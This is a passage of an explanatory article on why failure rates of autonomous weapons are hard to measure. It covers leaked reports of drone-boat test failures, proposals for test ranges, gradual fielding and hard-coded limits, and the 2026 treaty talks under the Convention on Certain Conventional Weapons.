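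Combat video has serious gaps as evidence of a failure rate. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment, so they have much more reason to submit successful strikes than mistakes. A drone that loses its video link may leave no record. Suppose 1,000 drones choose their own targets, 600 send back usable video, and the video shows six wrong attacks, an apparent error rate of 1%. If the other 400 lost their links because of jamming, smoke or bad weather, their software may have been operating in harder conditions. An error rate of 5% among them would add 20 wrong attacks and raise the overall rate to 2.6%, but nobody could calculate this from the video.

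Autonomous weapons also have no independent check like the one IIHS provided for Waymo. The people who hold the data are fighting a war or selling weapons, and they have good military reasons to keep weaknesses secret. Even a company that receives a trial report from the front has no duty to publish it.

Most of what the public knows about American trials comes from leaks. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed in another Navy exercise that May. It also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing and development.

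Anduril's argument is reasonable, since a test programme in which nothing fails is probably too easy. But these reports do not show whether later versions fixed the faults. They also leave out how many trials succeeded, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, just as robotaxi crash reports without mileage cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

### Better tests and a gradual start

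Mary Cummings's call for physical test ranges and shared protocols has some official support. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for standard methods of testing AI in national security. It didn't specify whether the range would be physical, and agencies may keep some of the methods secret. Allies could still use shared methods to compare results without revealing how a weapon works. Each would need to report the test conditions, the number of trials and how it defined a wrong engagement.

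CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that tests should cover more than the munition, and that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This is sensible, because a munition that flies exactly to the coordinates it receives will still hit the wrong building if the software gave it the wrong coordinates.

Porter and colleagues suggest gradually fielding weapons that are too dangerous to test fully and too complicated to simulate well, an approach based on how hospitals train doctors. The weapon is trained for all its tasks, but the military first uses it only for the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with more autonomy. Testers compare those choices with what people decided, and expand its autonomy step by step if it performs well.

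Recording choices in this way would supply one of the denominators that combat data lack. Suppose that reconnaissance drones with such software examine 30,000 civilian vehicles, and the software would have attacked three of them. The estimated rate is one in 10,000, with an upper bound of about one in 3,900. Unlike reports of strikes, the record would include the 29,997 vehicles that the software left alone. But somebody would have to establish afterwards which vehicles were civilian, and an enemy may not start trying to deceive the software until it begins to shoot.

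Porter and colleagues also recommend building data recorders into autonomous systems, along with the means to collect the recordings from exercises and missions. A munition that destroys itself also destroys its recorder, and the enemy may jam its radio, so recording many flights without explosives may be more practical.

Limits on targets, area and duration reduce how much the tests have to cover. Engineers can also use ordinary code to stop a weapon from attacking outside a set area or after 30 minutes, and they can check that code far more thoroughly than a neural network. The area limit still depends on the weapon determining its location correctly. The directive already requires a weapon to work within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or seek operator input if it cannot.

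### The treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants such limits to be binding. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It proposes restricting all others to targets that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, and keeping them away from civilians. People would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

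A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects would make testing central, since a state could hardly claim to predict a weapon's effects without evidence. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would avoid some of the hardest tests. Developers would not have to show that a weapon can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, which is harder than recognising a tank.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, 42 of them said the draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, states agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India. But when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the United States and Russia were expected to oppose talks on binding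 rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter that draws on several news reports, the 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, explained that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The instrument may not be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately delaying the talks. One news report lists France and Germany among the supporters of binding rules, while another lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

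Supporters of a treaty argue that national policies are too easy to change or waive, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks civilians. The United States maintains that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, which is true, but that law doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Opponents also argue that a treaty would be hard to enforce, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one without any change an inspector could see. A treaty could require states to keep test records and logs of each attack, but states would have to be willing to share them.

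The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the outcome in 2028. If one does, countries that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have not joined either treaty.
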